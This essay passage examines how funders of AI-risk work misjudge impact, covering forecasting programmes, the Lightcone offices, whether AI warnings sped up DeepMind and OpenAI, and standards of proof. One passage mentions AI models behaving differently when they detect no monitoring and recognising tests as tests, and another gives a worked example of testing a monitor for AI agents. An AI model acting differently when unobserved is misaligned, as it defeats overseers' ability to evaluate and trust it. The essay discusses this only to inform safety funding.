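In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former British Treasury official complains that funders did the opposite, spending tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research that few officials read, even after Britain had closed its own internal forecasting market. The team that trains 50,000 British policy staff was interested in the official's work, but no funder would cover the six months needed to get through procurement. The official wanted that money and so isn't a neutral witness, but the interviews in Washington support this complaint, as does a study of seasonal climate forecasts. In *Barriers and enablers to the use of seasonal climate forecasts*, Bruno Soares and Dessai (2016) conducted 75 interviews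 with European organisations in fields such as energy and farming, and found that most of the organisations didn't use the forecasts.

The dispute sharpened in 2026, when a former top-ranked player on the prediction platform Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but that most details were confidential. In one public case, a forecasting tournament helped persuade Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better AI benchmarks, because the forecasters expected most existing ones to stop being useful within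 a few years.

That is a real decision about AI, the kind of example missing from the 2025 debate on better futures. But Coefficient Giving was much easier to persuade than a ministry would be, because it already uses forecasts to test its own grantmakers' judgement. Its Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds.

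A funder can catch this mistake by listing everything that has to happen first for each path and looking for an item that appears on every list. The next grant should probably go to that item.

### The far end of the chain

If decision-makers started to act on forecasts, supporters of a forecasting programme would probably declare success. Wiblin warns that people who favour broad plans usually don't examine the later steps between the programme and the long-run outcome. A forecast that AI will soon do most programming helps a regulator prepare, but it also helps an investor choose which companies to back.

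The forecasts could also be wrong in a way that does harm. One critic of the Forecasting Research Institute complained that superforecasters in one of its tournaments had given AI an absurdly low chance of causing human extinction. If companies relied on such estimates, their safety policies may have become worse. The institute's chief executive answered that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists roughly agree. That answer is reasonable for those risks. But the chief executive also admitted that both groups often underestimate AI progress, so a government that trusted such forecasts might prepare later than one that ignored them.

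A causal diagram should not end at "better decisions". The funder should name the people who will use the new capacity and say what each of them will probably do differently before judging whether the world will be safer.

### Strengthening everyone alike

A programme that helps everyone in a field also helps the people creating the danger, and they may be better placed to use the help. From August 2021 to March 2023, Lightcone ran an office in Berkeley, California, for people working on existential risk and related projects. It closed largely because Lightcone's director, Oliver Habryka, had come to doubt that the community it served was good for the world. Habryka writes in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) that he could no longer justify work that "pretty indiscriminately" made everything around it grow. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose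 founder was a major donor to effective altruism, had added to his doubts. He also thought that people worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably made advanced AI arrive sooner.

To avoid this mistake, a funder can ask how much the same grant would help a company racing to build AI. The company would benefit greatly from a free office, a course in machine learning or a large conference, but much less from training for government inspectors, unless it hired them.

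### Whether raising concern about AI sped it up

Someone who warns that AI could soon be powerful enough to kill everyone is also saying that AI could soon be extremely powerful. Some listeners will be frightened, but others will want to build it, or decide they should build it before someone less careful does.

There is good evidence that this happened. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* describes about twenty people in the area south of San Francisco who were already worried about AI in 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the best known. *Book Review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes how Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected very advanced AI. Thiel later backed DeepMind.

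Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), he credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get money and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing a critic, so his claim that Yudkowsky did the most shouldn't count for much, but the claim about DeepMind fits Mallaby's account.

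OpenAI's origins are better documented because its founders went to court. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and said the company grew out of an argument with Larry Page of Google, who had called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Evidence submitted before the trial shows that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk was suing OpenAI, so he had a motive to emphasise its founders' good intentions. But Altman, who disagreed with him about most other things, also says they wanted to develop AGI safely, ABC News reports.

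It is much harder to say how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman told an interviewer it was impossible to overstate how far outside the mainstream AGI was in 2014, and that pursuing it could ruin a career. If so few people were willing to try, each one who did may have mattered a lot. But Musk testified that Google already had all the money, computers and talent. If so, Google might have built much the same systems a little later without any rival. Part of Google's strength came from buying DeepMind, though, which had raised money with the help of an introduction from Yudkowsky, so Google's lead doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had worried.

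Concern about AI risk also brought money and people into protective work. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that OpenAI has made grants for research on aligning superhuman systems since 2023. Much of this funding would probably not exist if nobody had warned about the risk. Some people add that, without the early warnings, people who dismissed the danger would now run the leading companies. Others reply that AI researchers would have taken it seriously anyway once they saw what the systems could do.

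In *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that these movements had remarkable influence on the laboratories but doesn't share Habryka's regret. Another argument is that the acceleration itself was useful, because a later start would have given developers more and cheaper hardware, allowing a more sudden jump in capability.

In terms of the timing model used earlier, the disagreement is about how far warnings bring forward the danger and how far they bring forward the defence. Suppose the model's total risk of 11.4 per cent is the risk without warnings. If warnings bring the danger forward by one year and the defence by three, the risk falls to 7.8 per cent. If they bring the danger forward by three years and the defence by one, it rises to 14.9 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of either shift. The evidence is strong enough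 to reject the idea that raising concern automatically reduces risk, but too weak to show that raising concern did harm overall.

It also suggests choosing the audience carefully. A public lecture on how AI will soon be able to do almost anything may encourage would-be founders much more than a briefing for insurers on how AI agents fail.

### Convenient agreement

The director of a foundation that has spent twenty years on girls' education might become convinced that AI will determine the long-run future, look at the evidence again, and conclude that girls' education is the best way to make AI go well. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best programme were the one the foundation already runs.

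Suppose each programme has one score for its benefits today and another for its long-run benefits, and both scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. With only two programmes, the one that does more good today has a two-thirds chance of also being better for the long run. With 100, the best one for today has only about an 11 per cent chance of being the best for the long run. It will usually still be a good one, but on average its long-run score is only half as far above the mean as the highest long-run score. The same programme is more likely to be best on both scores if a few programmes are far better than all the others, or if the two scores are more closely related.

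The director's conclusion is more likely to come from attachment to the old programme than from such a coincidence. One common sign of attachment is objecting, correctly, that direct work on AI is speculative, and then relying on education's effects on AI without asking whether those are even more speculative.

A better sign is whether the new aim has changed the foundation's grants. If it now funds schools to improve the outcome of AI, it should probably choose different schools, perhaps for older pupils in countries that build or regulate AI. If it makes exactly the same grants as before, it has probably just found another reason for what it had already decided to do.

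The critic of forecasting makes this accusation against effective altruists, who enjoy forecasting and have made it part of their culture. The critic also told the institute's chief executive that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. The risk of bias is a reason to check their claims more carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

People who favour narrow measures make the same mistake. Habryka worried that Anthropic's plan amounted to doing a lot of capabilities research to have influence when AI became dangerous. A company that sells AI has an interest in believing that building more of it is also the safest course. The company may be right, because some safety research needs the most capable models, but outsiders should want better evidence than its confidence.

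### Activity and small sums

Activity is easy to report because it appears at once and usually grows with the budget. The intelligence agencies' market collected 190,000 forecasts but produced only roughly 10 to 20 citations. Lightcone estimated from keycard records that 500 to 600 people had used its offices, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Neither count could show whether anyone had made AI safer. A busier office would look like a success even if most of its visitors went on to speed up dangerous research.

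A funder can instead ask for an example of a decision that somebody would have made differently without the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that governments regularly review how forecasts influenced decisions and what happened next. A funder can also set up the comparison beforehand. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) forecast the outcomes of 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money in July, depending on whether a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. Before seeing the forecasts, donors can write down how much they would give, then compare it with what they actually give.

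Another mistake is to infer what a small gift will add from what a whole field has achieved. Kalshi and Polymarket, two commercial prediction markets, have each raised billions of dollars. Another $1 million for a general prediction platform would add at most about 0.05 per cent to that total, which would achieve little if returns are logarithmic. But much of the commercial money supports bets on basketball and the price of Bitcoin, so forecasting for an AI regulator may still be underfunded. The funder should express the gift as a percentage of what others already spend on the specific task it would support.

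### Long chains and single scenarios

Choosing a narrow measure instead can lead to other mistakes. The six-step chain described earlier has only a 26 per cent chance of success, although each step has an 80 per cent chance. Small errors in estimating each step also compound. If the true chance at each step is 70 per cent, the whole chain succeeds about 12 per cent of the time, so overestimating each step by ten percentage points more than doubles the estimate for the chain.

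A foundation might fund a doctorate in the hope of changing how one kind of model learns. The student has to finish, find a method, and show that it works on large models. A developer then has to notice the method and adopt it while that kind of model is still in use. Cotton-Barratt distrusts indirect, narrow measures like this one most. Indirect measures have more opportunities to be broad, but if all their paths share an unlikely step, they are nearly as fragile as a measure with only one path.

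Before deciding, the foundation could get a probability for each step from someone who isn't seeking the grant, and multiply them together. It could also look for steps to remove. For example, it could pay a developer's own staff to test promising methods instead of waiting for someone there to come across a thesis.

Plans can also fit one scenario too closely. Founding OpenAI made most sense if the main danger was a careless company with no serious competitor. Creating a more careful rival would help less, and might do harm, if it started a race or if its founders fell out over how to run it. In 2024 Musk, one of the co-founders, sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission.

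Wiblin is most enthusiastic about building capacities that would reduce risk in a wide range of scenarios, but a plan that fits only one scenario can still have a higher expected value. If a narrow plan is worth 10 units in one scenario and nothing in any other, and a broad plan is worth 2 units in every scenario, the narrow plan is better when its scenario has a 30 per cent chance, but not when it has a 15 per cent chance. The mistake is to compare the 10 with the 2 and ignore the probability. Scoring the narrow plan in three or four quite different futures, including one its supporters think unlikely, would reveal this mistake.

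### What is easy to measure

Narrow measures often come with a number, and people can easily start to care more about the number than the outcome. The former Treasury official thinks this happened to forecasters, who compete over small differences in accuracy because accuracy wins them status and jobs. Officials hardly care whether a forecast is 2 per cent more accurate. They may gain much more from finding that two people in the same meeting disagree by 40 percentage points about how likely an event is, because they can then ask why, but accuracy scores don't measure this benefit.

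The 2026 exercise on donations had a similar limit. It left out proposals that didn't suit the outcome being forecast, including community spaces and awareness-raising projects. That was sensible for a forecasting exercise, but a donor who considered only the 18 proposals would have excluded much broad work without deciding that it was worse.

Before looking at any scores, a funder can write down what evidence would show that the problem was shrinking, then check how much of that evidence the scores capture. For AI deception, a funder would most want to know how models behave when they don't detect any monitoring, and a test that models can recognise as a test captures only part of that.

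### Standards of proof

Cotton-Barratt's higher standard of proof for direct, narrow measures reflects how cheap they usually are to test, even though broad programmes are usually harder to understand. Suppose a funder thinks a new monitor for AI agents has an even chance of working. A cheap test passes 90 per cent of monitors that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. A pass raises the funder's confidence to about 82 per cent and a failure lowers it to about 11 per cent, so it would be foolish to pay for the monitor without running the test.

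Suppose the funder is also undecided about a science-teaching programme. After a year, the programme has a 55 per cent chance of showing promising results if it will eventually help, and a 45 per cent chance if it won't. Promising results would raise the funder's confidence only from 50 to 55 per cent. A funder who waited for evidence as strong as the evidence for the monitor would never fund such programmes, however valuable they might be.

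This can easily become an excuse, because supporters of a broad programme can say for decades that its benefits are too diffuse to measure or too confidential to discuss. The lower standard should therefore apply only to the steps that nobody can test at a reasonable cost. A step shared by all the paths is usually specific enough for a funder to hold it to the same standard as a narrow measure. For example, a forecasting programme may never be able to show that it improved the world a century from now. But within a year or two it should be able to show a funder, in confidence if necessary, a decision about AI that an official made differently because of a forecast.
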